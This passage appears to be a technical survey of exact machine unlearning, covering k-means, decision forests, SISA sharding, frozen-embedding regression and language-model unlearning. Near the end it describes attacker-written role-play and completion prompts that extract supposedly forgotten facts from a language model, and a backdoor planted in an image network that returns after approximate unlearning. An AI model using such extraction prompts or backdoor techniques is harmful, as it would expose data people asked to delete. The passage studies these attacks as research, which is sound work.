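Quantised k-means rounds each average to a randomly shifted grid and retrains if the deletion would change a rounded centre. The simplest case has one cluster on a line and a single iteration. Suppose the grid spacing is 0.05 and deleting a point moves the average from 0.400 to 0.405. This example ignores the rare case in which the deleted point was the seed. Because the shift is random, the rounded centre is equally likely to fall anywhere within 0.025 of the average.

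- Original training puts the centre between 0.375 and 0.425.
- Retraining puts it between 0.380 and 0.430.
- The program keeps the old centre if it lies between 0.380 and 0.425, which has a probability of 90%.
- In the other 10% of cases, a fresh run puts the centre anywhere between 0.380 and 0.430.

Retraining would put the centre between 0.425 and 0.430 with probability 10%. After the deletion, the probability is only 1%, because the centre can get there only through a fresh run, and only one fresh run in ten ends there. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. In this example it is 0.09. If the average moves by s and the grid spacing is ε, the distance is

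(s/ε)(1 − s/ε).

If the operator had ignored the request, the distance would have been s/ε, or 0.10, so the deletion closed only a tenth of the gap between the old distribution and the right one. If only one deletion in a hundred forces a rerun, a fresh rerun closes just a hundredth of the gap, though the gap is then also small. In this one-step case the error is largest, at 0.25, when half of all deletions force a rerun. The MNIST timings suggest that nearly half the requests did so, but real runs have several iterations, which the formula doesn't cover.

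Reusing the saved shift removes the error. In the 10% of runs that fail the check, the old centre lay between 0.375 and 0.380. On the same grid, the new average rounds to the next grid point, 0.05 higher, which puts it between 0.425 and 0.430, the range that was too rare before. The distance falls to 0, and the program also does less work because it can keep every iteration before the one that changed. For later iterations it may use the saved shifts or draw new ones, since the check has not yet used the saved ones.

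Ginart and colleagues give their exactness proof in an appendix. For the results that the program keeps, they drop the condition that the centres were stable. That condition matters because the kept runs are not typical, since the program keeps only those whose shifts meant that the deletion made no difference. The printed procedure specifies only retraining from scratch, which most programmers would take to mean using fresh random numbers.

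NeurIPS (2019) published the paper's three reviews, and none of the reviewers raised this point. One reviewer read the appendix in some detail, though not line by line, and found the arguments convincing. That reviewer caught smaller errors, including the missing division in the balance correction and a mismatch in the range of the shift, which is −0.5 to 0.5 in the text but 0 to 1 in the algorithm. The mismatch is harmless because moving a grid by one full spacing gives the same grid. Another reviewer wrote that they had not checked the proofs.

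### Restarting the seeds

Quantised k-means also retrains from scratch if the deleted point was one of the starting centres. The random choice of starting centres depends on the data, so the rule about reusing U does not apply directly, and a small case has to be worked out by hand.

Suppose k-means++ runs with k = 2 on the points 0, 1, 3 and 10, and someone then deletes 10. The algorithm chooses the second seed with probability proportional to its squared distance from the first, so it chooses 10 with probability 100/110 if the first seed is 0, 81/86 if it is 1, and 49/62 if it is 3. If 10 is not a seed, which happens in only 9% of runs, the program keeps the seeds. Otherwise it starts again on 0, 1 and 3.

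| First seed | Kept from the original run | After the deletion | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 32.6% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 31.8% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 35.6% | 33.3% |

The restarts add the same amount to each row, so the whole bias comes from the kept runs. These favour 3 because it is the point closest to 10, which makes 10 least likely to be chosen as the second seed after it. An outlier like 10 is nearly always a seed, so most runs restart and the bias stays small. But even when a point is not a seed, the seeds still carry some information about it.

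Pan and colleagues give two reasons why their reseeding procedure is exact. One is a lemma that the updated seeds have the same distribution as those from a new run. This holds because the procedure keeps the seeds chosen before the deleted one and redraws only from that step onwards. The other is that seeds are real data points, so a set of seeds without the deleted point contains no information about it. The table shows that this second reason is not enough, since it would apply equally to a full restart.

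In the example, the first seed is now 3 with probability 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/3, as in retraining. If the first seed is 3, the second is 0 with probability

9/62 + 49/62 × 9/13 = 9/13,

which is also what retraining gives, since 0 and 1 have squared distances of 9 and 4 from 3. The same calculation works for any weights. If the weights add up to W and the deleted point has weight w, a remaining point with weight v ends up with probability

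v/W + (w/W) × v/(W − w) = v/(W − w).

The program must also redraw all the later seeds, because their weights depend on the seed that changed. With this change and the saved shifts, quantised k-means passes both tests.

### Choices that survive a deletion

Using fresh random numbers after a deletion introduces no bias if the decision to keep a result does not depend on the random numbers that produced it. Divide-and-conquer k-means meets this condition. It assigns points to leaves independently, so the remaining assignments stay valid, and it keeps a leaf's clustering if the deleted point was not in that leaf, regardless of the random numbers used in the clustering. The number of leaves depends only on the number of points, so retraining when the number of leaves changes also introduces no bias.

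Reusing the original random choices would fail if the program split the points into leaves of equal size. Suppose it shuffles six points and cuts them into two leaves of three, and someone then deletes two points at random. With probability 2/5, both come from the same leaf, so the deletion produces groups of three and one. Retraining on the four remaining points would always give two groups of two.

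The server in Pan and colleagues' federated clustering also passes if the clients report correct counts. It keeps the global centres if the clients' combined summary is unchanged and otherwise reruns k-means++ with fresh random numbers, so the decision depends on the summary and not on the server's own random choices.

Most of the random choices in DaRE forests are safe to reuse for the same reason. Whether the program rebuilds the subtree below a node depends on the node's counts and candidate thresholds, not on the random choices inside the subtree.

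A deletion can also reuse a random threshold near the top of a DaRE tree if the threshold still lies within the range of the remaining data. Suppose the patients' ages at a random node run from 20 to 90, and the only 90-year-old's record is deleted, leaving 80 as the oldest age. DaRE keeps a threshold below 80 and replaces one between 80 and 90 with a new uniform draw between 20 and 80. A threshold drawn uniformly between 20 and 90 is uniform between 20 and 80 if it falls below 80, so kept and redrawn thresholds both have the same distribution as in retraining.

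### Thresholds that a deletion creates

Nodes that pick the best split are harder to update. Each stores k random valid thresholds per attribute, where a valid threshold lies halfway between neighbouring values with different labels. If a deletion makes a stored threshold invalid, the node replaces it with a valid one it has not already stored.

Brophy and Lowd use a counting argument to prove that this is exact. If n thresholds are valid before the deletion and m of them become invalid, every set of k of the remaining n − m should be equally likely. They prove this first for m = 1, then for larger m by invalidating one threshold at a time. The argument works as long as deletions only remove valid thresholds, but a deletion can also create one by making two values neighbours.

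Suppose four patients at a node are aged 40, 50, 60 and 70, and only the youngest and the oldest were readmitted to hospital. The valid thresholds are 45 and 65. If the 60-year-old's data are deleted, 50 and 70 become neighbours with different labels. The threshold 65 disappears, and a new one at 60 is valid. With k = 1, the printed procedure then works as follows:

- If the stored threshold was 45, nothing changes for its neighbours, 40 and 50. The program keeps it and does not notice the new threshold.
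- If it was 65, the program draws again from 45 and 60.

The node therefore ends up with 45 with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and with 60 with probability 1/4. Retraining would give each a probability of 1/2. Like the proof, Brophy and Lowd's detailed pseudocode replaces only the stored thresholds that are invalid.

This case is not rare. If all patients at a node have different ages, a deletion creates a new valid threshold whenever the deleted patient's label differs from that of exactly one neighbour. If it differs from both, two thresholds disappear, none appears, and the proof applies. If a node stores 10 of its 100 valid thresholds, retraining would store the new threshold 10% of the time. The printed procedure stores it only if the lost threshold was among the 10 and the redraw then picks the new one from the 91 available, which happens about 0.1% of the time. After many deletions,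 thresholds that have appeared since training will be rarer among the stored thresholds than they would be after retraining. Nodes with at most k valid thresholds avoid this error because they store all of them.

The new threshold should replace the one that disappeared. If the node had stored 65, it now stores 60, and if it had stored 45, it still does. The thresholds 45 and 60 then each have probability 1/2. A deletion can create a valid threshold only if it also removes at least one, so there is always one to replace. When patients share ages, a deletion may remove two and create one. The new threshold then replaces one of them, chosen by a rule fixed in advance, and the program handles the other as the proof describes.

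Inheritance would probably also make deletions faster. The threshold 60 divides the three remaining patients just as 65 did, so if 65 was the best split, the program could keep everything below the node instead of choosing another candidate and rebuilding.

The gap affects Brophy and Lowd's statement that attacks which try to tell whether an example was in the training data are guaranteed to fail for deleted examples. That guarantee requires the distributions to be equal. In practice, an attacker would probably gain very little from a shortage of certain thresholds, and the gap hardly affects the paper's measurements of speed and accuracy.

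### How little recomputation is possible

In 2021 Ullah and colleagues put such methods into a common framework. A deletion must turn a result distributed as in the original training into one distributed as in retraining, and it should reuse the old result as often as possible.

Suppose there are only three possible models, A, B and C. The deletion makes A less likely and B more likely:

| Model | Original training | Retraining | Fresh run after a rejection | Always B after a rejection |
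|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 44% | 40% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 34% | 40% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 22% | 20% |

The likelihood test from noisy gradient descent would always keep B and C and would keep A four times out of five, so it would reject 10% of all runs. Only B would then be too rare, so the rejected runs must all end in B to make up the shortfall. If the program instead retrains with fresh random numbers, some of these runs end in A or C. The second-to-last column shows the result.

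In this example the total variation distance between original training and retraining is 0.10, so no exact method could change the model in fewer than 10% of cases. In general, under any coupling, the two results differ with probability at least equal to the total variation distance, and a maximal coupling reaches this minimum. Retraining with fresh random numbers is also a coupling, but it reuses none of the original run's random choices.

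The rounded centre is a maximal coupling. With the saved shift, the centre changes with probability s/ε, which is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. The coupling is still maximal in several dimensions if each has its own shift. For the numbers 2, 4 and 9, deleting 9 leaves 2 and 4 short by the same amount of probability. The missing probability is therefore split between them as in a retraining run, so a fresh draw happens to be correct.

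For a ρ-stable algorithm, a maximal coupling gives exact deletion with recomputation in at most a fraction ρ of cases. In the remaining cases, Ullah and Arora note, the same sample serves both datasets. Stability guarantees only that such a method exists. To run it, a program must know how likely its model is under both the old and new distributions. If the model is rejected, the program must also be able to sample from the excess of the new distribution over the old one.

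Ullah and colleagues reuse the original run's random choices in ordinary gradient descent on small random batches, where the choice of batches is the only random element. The program saves the batches and, when an example is deleted, checks whether any of them contained it. If none did, the model stays unchanged. Otherwise, training resumes from the first step that used the example, with new batches drawn from the remaining data.

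Batch sampling passes the test that the full restart of k-means++ fails. Each example has the same chance of being in a batch whatever happened in earlier steps, so runs that never used the deleted example are a fair sample of retraining runs. Even completely restarting the runs that did use it would be exact. With k-means++, by contrast, the chance of picking the deleted point depends on the seeds already chosen. The argument assumes that retraining would use the same batch size and number of steps.

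The original run has no record of an added example, so the program decides at random whether each step's batch would have included it. With n old examples and batches of size m, the probability is m/(n + 1). At the first step where the example is included, the program replaces a random member of that batch with it and continues training from there.

The method is simple, but it uses little of the data, since the batches contain only about ρn examples in total. With a million examples and ρ = 0.01, training uses about 10,000 of them, and 99% of deletions need no recomputation. The error above the best possible is, up to constants, 1/√(ρn), or 0.01, about what one would expect from training on a random sample of 10,000. An operator could get a similar effect by drawing such a sample once and training only on it.

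For the same share of recomputation, the error bound for their noisy gradient descent with d parameters is, up to constants, (√d/(ρn))^(4/5), or about 0.004 with 100 parameters. This bound is smaller than the one for the algorithm without noise only when the model has fewer than about 1,000 parameters.

The noisy algorithm's coupling is exact but not maximal, because testing each step separately makes retraining about √T times more likely over T steps than necessary. Ullah and colleagues think that a maximal coupling would probably test the whole run at once. When a single-step test fails, the program can use the mirror image, but when a whole-run test fails, it would have to draw an entire training run from the part of the retraining distribution that accepted runs don't cover. Ullah and colleagues leave that problem open.

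## Can neural networks be unlearned exactly?

When Zhang and colleagues reviewed the field in 2026, exact unlearning still typically meant retraining from scratch. The faster exact methods for neural networks either split the training data among many networks or leave most of the network fixed.

### Why the earlier methods do not carry over

Neural networks train by gradient descent, so storing sums over the training data would help only if a few such sums were enough to compute the gradient at any parameter values, as they are for least squares. Nobody has found such sums for ordinary networks. Size would be an obstacle even for a linear model, because XᵀX for a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries.

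Quantised k-means, which rounds its cluster centres, already needed frequent retraining on MNIST, where each centre has 784 coordinates, and a neural network has millions or billions of parameters.

Unlearning with noisy gradient descent remains exact for neural networks, but the noise reduces their accuracy too much. With a million examples and ρ = 0.01, the term √d/(nρ) in Ullah and Arora's error bound reaches 1 at 100 million parameters. A bound that large guarantees nothing, and it holds only for convex error functions.

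The method also has to save the parameters after every step, which takes about 40 terabytes for 100 million parameters and 100,000 steps at four bytes per number. Ullah and colleagues note that an operator using their version without noise can keep only the record of batches and the final model, because their bound on the expected deletion time already allows for full retraining whenever the check fails. This saves storage but means more computation after each failed check.

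### Splitting the data among many networks

SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training, limits how much of the computation any one example can affect. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Machine Unlearning*, which shares its main title with the paper by Baumhauer and colleagues. Training works as follows:

1. Divide the data at random into S shards and train a separate network on each, with no exchange between them.
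2. Divide each shard into R slices. Train on the first slice and save the parameters, continue on the first two slices and save again, and so on.
3. To classify a new input, let every network choose a label and take the majority.

To delete an example, the program finds its shard and slice, loads the parameters saved just before that slice was added, and continues training from there without the example. The networks trained on other shards stay the same.

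Suppose a shard has four slices, and each stage makes the same number of passes over the slices it uses. The stages then take 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of work, 10 in total. Deleting an example from the last slice takes 4 units because it affects only the last stage, while deleting one from the first slice takes all 10. The average over the four slices is (10 + 9 + 7 + 4)/4 = 7.5, so slicing saves a quarter of the work. With R slices, the expected share of work is 2/3 + 1/(3R), so slicing can never make deletion more than 1.5 times faster on average. Slicing also requires storage for the parameters saved at each stage, which comes to 1,000 sets for 20 shards with 50 slices each.

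Shards save more, but their advantage shrinks when requests arrive in batches. A given request misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/S, so all B requests miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^B. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

S(1 − (1 − 1/S)^B).

With 20 shards, this gives:

| Requests in the batch | Expected shards to retrain | Share of all shards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% |
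| 8 | 6.7 | 34% |
| 18 | 12.1 | 60% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |

At three requests per shard, almost none of the saving remains. Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards, 50 slices and batches of requests covering 0.003% of each dataset. SISA was 4.63 times faster than retraining for 8 requests on 250,000 shopping records, and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on about 600,000 photographs of house numbers. Both speed-ups are higher than the table alone would give, presumably because of slicing. Citing data from Google, Bourtoule and colleagues argue that real requests concern only about one example in a million, in which case most batches would be small.

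Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on these two simple tasks. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, SISA was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and its top-5 accuracy was 19.45 points below the 92.87% reached by ordinary training. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses. With 20 shards, each network trains on about 64 photographs per class instead of about 1,280, and voting recovers only part of the lost accuracy. Averaging the networks' probabilities instead of counting votes reduced the average accuracy loss from 16.1 to 11.8 points.

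Bourtoule and colleagues also tried training another model to weight the votes. The gain was modest, and that model would need retraining whenever someone asked to delete an example it was trained on.

Bourtoule and colleagues assume shards of equal size, which makes deletion inexact for the same reason that equal-sized leaves do in divide-and-conquer k-means. Assigning each example to a shard and a slice independently of the other examples avoids the problem.

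An operator who can predict which people are likely to request deletion can put their data in separate, small shards, which reduces the computation needed to delete it. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that this could make predictions less fair, for example if people from groups that a model treats badly request deletion more often.

### Stored sums over a frozen network

Many systems start from a network that someone else trained on public data, so an operator can keep most of that network fixed and train only the last part. Bourtoule and colleagues started from a network trained on ImageNet and applied SISA with 10 shards to a different task with 100 classes. The loss in top-5 accuracy fell below 1 percentage point. This method can unlearn only examples from the new task, because the ImageNet photographs still influence the starting network.

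If the whole starting network stays frozen, stored sums become useful again. The network turns each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and ridge regression predicts the class from the embeddings. Subtracting an example's contribution from the stored sums deletes it from the regression.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with 45,000 images and embeddings from DINOv2, a public vision network. Solving again after a deletion was 52 to 70 times faster than refitting from the embeddings, and correcting a stored inverse was 158 to 193 times faster. SISA was only 4 to 14 times faster on the same problem.

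Solving again is at most about 3N/d times faster than refitting, where N is the number of examples and d is the number of embedding dimensions. With 45,000 examples and 1,024 dimensions, the speedup is at most about 132, even if the request is to delete a single image.

### Bins that correct a small model

Ridge regression can only separate classes in the embedding space with straight boundaries. Tavory and colleagues replace it with a model that can fit more complicated patterns and from which data can still be removed by subtraction. Their method, quantized sufficient statistics, divides the system into a frozen "schema" and "content" that changes when data is deleted.

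The schema consists of the small base model and the bins that correct it, and the content consists of the sums and counts in the bins. A prediction is the base model's output plus a weighted sum of the average errors in the bins where the new input falls. Cross-validation sets the weight, using the random 0.5% of examples that trained the base model, and a weight of zero leaves the base model's output unchanged.

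If the deleted example is outside that subset, deletion takes only a subtraction from the content, which Tavory and colleagues call the fast path. Otherwise, a rebuild is necessary.

The fast path takes the same time for a thousand examples as for a million. On average a deletion takes

(1 − ρ) × fast path + ρ × rebuild,

where ρ is the subset's share of the data, here 0.005. For HIGGS, with 11 million examples, the expected time is 18 seconds. That is consistent with a rebuild of nearly an hour once in every 200 deletions. SISA takes 114 seconds, about six times as long, although one sentence in the paper gives the speedup as 67.

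An operator can keep several copies of the system, each with its own random subset, so that one copy can stay in service while another rebuilds. With three copies, a deleted example is in all three subsets about once in eight million deletion requests. Three copies need three times as many rebuilds as one, because every subset that contains a deleted example must be rebuilt.

Large batches of deletions are riskier than Tavory and colleagues state. The probability that B deletions hit all p subsets is (1 − (1 − ρ)^B)^p. They write that a batch must exceed 1,300 deletions before this probability passes 1%, but for three copies their formula puts the threshold at 49 deletions.

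They compared the method with SISA on 15 datasets of images, text and tabular data, each with at least 50,000 examples. SISA used five shards and trained the same kind of small model on the same embeddings, so the comparison does not cover training deep networks from scratch. The table shows some of the results as percentages of correct predictions.

| Dataset | Classes | Base model alone | With bins | SISA |
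|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 81.4 | 94.4 | 92.1 |
| News topics (AG News) | 4 | 86.1 | 89.9 | 89.5 |
| Online comments (Jigsaw) | 2 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 92.7 |
| Particle physics (MiniBooNE) | 2 | 90.3 | 91.2 | 94.3 |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 2 | 72.8 | 73.0 | 74.0 |

The bins beat SISA on four datasets and trailed it by at most 2 points on seven more. Expected deletion times were 4 to 483 times shorter on the 13 datasets with few classes. The largest gain was on Jigsaw, where a deletion took 0.2 seconds instead of 109.

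Some of these results are less impressive when compared with the column for the base model alone. On 7 of the 13 datasets, adding the other 99.5% of the data through the bins raised accuracy by less than 1 point. Much of the accuracy on those datasets comes from the embeddings and the small subset, so an operator could discard the bins and lose little accuracy.

The method does badly when the bins have to separate many classes. On ImageNet it was 15.6 points behind SISA. It was also 10.7 points behind on Covertype, which has only seven classes (forest types), because the bins ignore class boundaries and often mix classes. About 97% of the examples in a first-level bin share a class on MNIST, but only 63% do on Covertype.

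All these figures are for label deletion, and the version that can delete whole examples is less accurate.

Tavory and colleagues tested the subtraction on nine datasets. They deleted 100 examples from each and compared the predictions with those from totals rebuilt under the same schema. The predictions matched exactly. They also matched after the labels of 640,000 ImageNet images, half the training set, were deleted, which lowered accuracy by 0.25 points.

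The random subset has to stay secret. Someone who knew which examples it contained could request deletions only outside it. The schema would then never change, whereas retraining would draw a new subset. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that exactness fails this way for features built from randomly chosen training images.

### Writing the weights instead of training them

In these image and text systems, the guarantee doesn't cover the network that produces the embeddings. For tabular data, Tavory and colleagues train the feature extractor on a small subset of the deletable data, so a rebuild replaces the extractor too.

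Bhattacharjee and colleagues removed the outside network. Before using any training images, they designed 544 filters by hand to detect edges and blobs of colour. After pooling, a fixed random projection reduces the filter outputs to 1,024 numbers per image, and ridge regression on these numbers produces the predictions. Even the constant that scales the features comes from images of random noise. They call the result a "written" network because a formula gives every weight, without gradient descent.

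Their system also trains on unlabelled images. In each of three rounds, it gives every unlabelled image the class with the highest score, adds these images to the stored sums, and solves for the weights again. A deletion can change one of these labels, which can change the weights and labels in the next round. In every round, the program therefore rechecks the labels whose highest score has only a small lead, as it does when it chooses λ again.

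The guarantee covers every weight in the written network, but the network classifies only 49% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with ten classes. With frozen DINOv2 features, accuracy is 98%, but the guarantee covers only the later stages. The written network also makes no random choices after its features are designed, so deletion stays exact even when people choose their requests after studying the model.

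### Updates that use only the forgotten data

Operators would like to avoid both special training and stored statistics. For a large language model with billions of parameters, reprocessing even a small fraction of the data can take too much computation. Many methods therefore use only the trained model and the examples to forget. The simplest is gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes the parameters to *increase* the error on those examples.

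Yu, He and colleagues show in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that such updates cannot in general match retraining if the model learned its data in stages. A model with one parameter, w, which starts at 0, illustrates why. Dataset A contains only the number 1, and dataset B only the number 3. Each stage trains on one dataset, setting w to the value that minimises the sum of its squared distances from that dataset's number and from the previous value of w.

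Training on A alone gives w = 0.5, which is the correct result after deleting B. Training on A and then B gives 1.75, and training on B and then A gives 1.25. Now apply gradient ascent to the squared distance from 3, with steps that each increase the distance by 10%:

| Steps of gradient ascent | Trained on A, then B | Trained on B, then A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 0.56 | −0.41 |

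The first model needs about seven steps to get close to 0.5, and the second needs about four. No fixed number of steps is right for both, because the update has no information about the order of training. The gap between the models also grows by 10% with every step, from 0.5 to 0.97 after seven.

The theorem extends this to linear models with more parameters than they need to fit the data. If two models learned the same two datasets in opposite orders, the gap between their predictions grows exponentially during gradient ascent. After enough steps, at least one of them must differ from the retrained model by more than any tolerance chosen in advance. The proof assumes squared error, two stages and a fixed step size. It also assumes a single retrained model, although if several stages remained, the result of retraining could depend on their order.

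Yu and colleagues took five language models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters and trained each further in four stages: general instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They placed the refusal stage at each of the four positions and kept the others in the same order, so the correct retrained model was the same in every case. They then tried to unlearn the refusals with gradient ascent and two gentler variants.

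In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the refusals had come last. The paper's table shows two exceptions, but its text mentions only one. On the largest models, the effect of unlearning on accuracy in school mathematics varied by more than 20 points with the order. The models diverged within a few steps, so at most one of them can match the retrained model, but these runs do not measure how far each one is from it.

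These updates worked worst when the unwanted stage came last, which is also when saved checkpoints would have made deletion easiest. An operator who had kept the model from just before that stage could have restored that model without any training.

The result does not apply to SISA, other methods that prepare for deletion during training, or methods that use the remaining data. Even for updates that use only the forgotten data, whether it applies depends on what the operator has. *Machine Unlearning for Gibbs Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Bermudez, Perlaza and Esnaola, 2026) gives an exact update for an idealised learner that picks each model with a probability that falls exponentially with the model's total error. Multiplying each model's probability by the exponential of its error on the forgotten data, suitably scaled, cancels that data's contribution.

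Suppose such a learner picks model P with probability 0.8 and model Q with probability 0.2, and the forgotten example had halved Q's weight relative to P's. Doubling Q's weight gives 0.8 to 0.4, so the new probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. These match retraining, provided that the retrained learner adjusts the strength of its randomness slightly so that each remaining example keeps the same weight. But the update requires the whole distribution over models, and the operator of a real network has one trained model and no practical way to calculate the probabilities of all the others.

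### How much an operator has to store

To unlearn exactly, an operator who no longer has the training data needs saved information about it, such as XᵀX in ridge regression, and sometimes needs a great deal.

Suppose a clinic's model is a single age threshold, the age of the youngest patient who was readmitted to hospital. If the readmitted patients were 52, 60 and 71, the threshold is 52. If the 52-year-old withdraws, it must become 60, and if the 60-year-old then withdraws, it must become 71. A system that can handle every possible request must therefore store all three ages.

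*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* proves a bound of this kind for updates that receive only the model and the forgotten examples. For threshold learners with n examples and N possible values, handling requests to forget up to m examples requires on the order of m log(N/n) bits of storage. With a million possible values, 1,000 examples and requests to forget up to 100, that is about 1,000 bits, up to a constant factor, compared with 20 bits for the threshold itself.

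According to the same paper, work from 2025 bounds the storage needed for learning and unlearning by the *eluder dimension* of the class of models. This is roughly the length of the longest list of inputs in which the correct answers to the earlier inputs never determine the answer to the next. For thresholds, the eluder dimension grows with the number of possible values, although one number is enough to describe the model.

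The people in the dataset can store some of the information needed for unlearning. In *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* (2023), the learner gives each example a "ticket" and keeps a small amount of central information. Anyone who asks for deletion returns the example with its ticket. In the clinic, each patient's ticket could hold the next-higher age. If the patients aged 52 and 60 withdraw together, the first ticket gives 60 and the second gives 71, so the clinic can set the new threshold to 71 without storing the full list of ages.

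In this simple version, each ticket reveals another patient's age unless the clinic encrypts it. If the 60-year-old leaves first, the clinic must also update the 52-year-old's ticket or keep a record of the person who left. Tickets also still require some storage. *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* proves that for any non-trivial class of models, the space required must grow with the number of examples.

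### Language models

Exactly unlearning some of a large language model's pretraining data still requires retraining from scratch, unless the developer prepared for it. Preparing with SISA would mean training many complete language models, each on a fraction of the text.

Data added later are easier to delete. An operator who fine-tunes a language model (trains it further on a smaller dataset) can keep the starting model and repeat the fine-tuning without the deleted example. This is exact for the fine-tuning data and is equivalent to SISA with one shard and two slices, the first being the original training set. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, all four stages together had only about 20,000 examples.

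Muresanu and colleagues avoid fine-tuning by putting a few chosen examples in the prompt, but Tavory and colleagues point out that every prediction then requires a full run of the language model. A ridge regression or a set of bins on top of a frozen language model takes less computation to update, but it suits tasks such as sorting news articles better than writing text.

Most work on language models therefore accepts an approximate result. Giving up exactness may save computation, but it does not necessarily make the model more accurate. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, study error functions with a single, well-curved minimum, which excludes deep networks. After deleting m of n examples, the best possible expected error above the optimum is, up to constants,

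1/n + (m/n)² e^(−2ε/(d+2)),

where d is the number of parameters and ε is the allowance in the definition of approximate unlearning. With 100 parameters, halving the second term from its value under retraining requires an ε of about 35. The probability of an outcome could then differ from its probability under retraining by a factor of more than 10¹⁵, which is hardly a guarantee.

The approximate methods used on language models usually come with no such guarantee, so researchers test them by asking the model questions. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on facts about 200 invented authors, then applied four fine-tuning methods to make it forget two of those authors. Several methods scored above 0.91 out of 1 on a standard measure of how closely the answers resemble those of a model that never learned the facts.

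They then had another language model write prompts to extract the forgotten facts, such as requests for role-play or sentences to complete, and revise the prompts that failed. An automatic judge scored each of the 1,280 responses for how much of the correct answer it revealed. Depending on the method, 72.8% to 84.3% of responses counted as leaks, compared with 87.5% for a model that had unlearned nothing. Translating the original questions into seven other languages produced a leakage of only 2.95%. *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), Microsoft Research's summary of the study, describes the result as a gap between appearing to forget and resisting recovery.

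The exact percentages may be unreliable. A response counted as a leak if it scored above 0.2, a low threshold, and people who checked ten responses agreed with the judge on seven. The test covered 40 questions about two authors. A model retrained without the data about those authors would be a better baseline than one that had unlearned nothing, because a multiple-choice prompt can lead any model to a correct answer. Still, a gap of 3 to 15 points from a model that never unlearned is very small for methods that had passed the standard test.

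Approximate methods can also hide information in image networks without removing it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues planted a backdoor in a network and then, knowing only 10% of the planted images, edited its last layer to remove the backdoor. The success rate fell to between 1.5% and 7.8%, but the backdoor returned after one to ten further training steps. Retraining without the known images left the backdoor working 76% to 100% of the time, because exact unlearning removes only the examples named in the request and the other 90% of the planted images were still in the data.

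## Does exact unlearning protect the person whose data was removed?

Someone who sees only the model after an exact deletion learns no more about the deleted example than they could from a retrained model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by deleting a random tenth of the data from each of 256 small ridge regression models. A membership inference attack did no better than guessing on the resulting models, and the same was true on retrained ones.

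A person who asks for deletion may expect that nobody can find out they were ever in the dataset and that the operator has kept nothing derived from their record. They may also want proof that the operator carried out the request. Exactness alone ensures none of this, and the guarantee it does give depends on an assumption about how people choose what to delete.

### Requests that depend on the model

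The formal definition from Ginart and colleagues covers only deletion requests that people make independently of the trained model. Gupta and colleagues describe a realistic exception, in which security researchers publish an attack that identifies some of the people in a model's training set, and those people then ask for deletion because of what the attack revealed.

The algorithm that picks one of the numbers 2, 4 and 9 at random has an exact deletion rule, which keeps the current pick unless that number is deleted. If a requester looks at the pick and then deletes one of the other two numbers, the pick never changes. For example, if the pick is 2 and the requester deletes 9, the model always stays at 2, whereas retraining on 2 and 4 would give 2 only half the time.

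Ginart and colleagues describe the same problem for divide-and-conquer k-means, which assigns each point to a random leaf and clusters the leaves separately. Their attacker can read the operator's saved state and request deletions. Suppose ten leaves hold about 100 points each, and the attacker deletes every point in the first leaf. Retraining would spread the remaining 900 points over all ten leaves, and the probability that the first one stays empty is 0.9⁹⁰⁰, or less than 10⁻⁴⁰. Deleting only half of the first leaf also gives the wrong distribution, because the final step gives the centres from every leaf the same weight, so each of the 50 points left in that leaf counts about twice as much as a point in any other leaf.

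Ginart and colleagues therefore define a *robust* deletion operation, which must match retraining even if an attacker who knows the model and the saved state chooses the example. Quantised k-means does not meet this definition, although they write that it does because it keeps the old centres only if the deletion would not have changed them. At worst, they argue, an attacker could force full retraining every time by always deleting a starting centre. But an attacker can also delete only points that were not starting centres. As long as no rounded centre changes, the program then always keeps the old starting centres, while retraining would draw new ones.

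Gupta and colleagues showed that an attacker does not need the saved state. Their example uses SISA with three shards and a dataset that contains every example twice. Each shard's model is a lookup table that gives the right label for its own examples and a dummy answer for everything else. The majority answer is right only if the two copies of an example are in different shards, which happens about two thirds of the time. The attacker deletes every example that the system gets right. Both copies of each remaining example are in the same shard, so the system now gets all of them wrong. Retraining would randomly assign the remaining examples to shards again, and the new system would get about two thirds of them right.

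They also attacked SISA with neural networks on three image datasets. Networks are often overconfident about examples they trained on, so the attacker guesses that an example belongs to the shard whose network is most confident in its correct label. The attacker then deletes only examples that seem to come from the first half of the shards. Under retraining, the networks from that half would be less accurate than the others in half of the trials. SISA's results deviated from this, so its deletions were not exact for these requests.

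Deterministic methods don't have this problem, because they make no random choices to exploit. Naive Bayes and ridge regression with stored sums stay exact whatever people choose to delete. Methods that draw all their random numbers after the request arrives also stay exact.

For other methods, Gupta and colleagues prove that any method that is exact for independent requests is also approximately correct for dependent ones if everything the operator publishes is differentially private with respect to the random choices made in training. This means that changing one of these choices, such as the random draw behind one shard, changes the probability of any published output only slightly. To prove the result, they imagine redrawing the random choices after each request, from the distribution implied by the requests so far. Because the outputs reveal so little about the choices, this distribution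 is almost the same as the original one.

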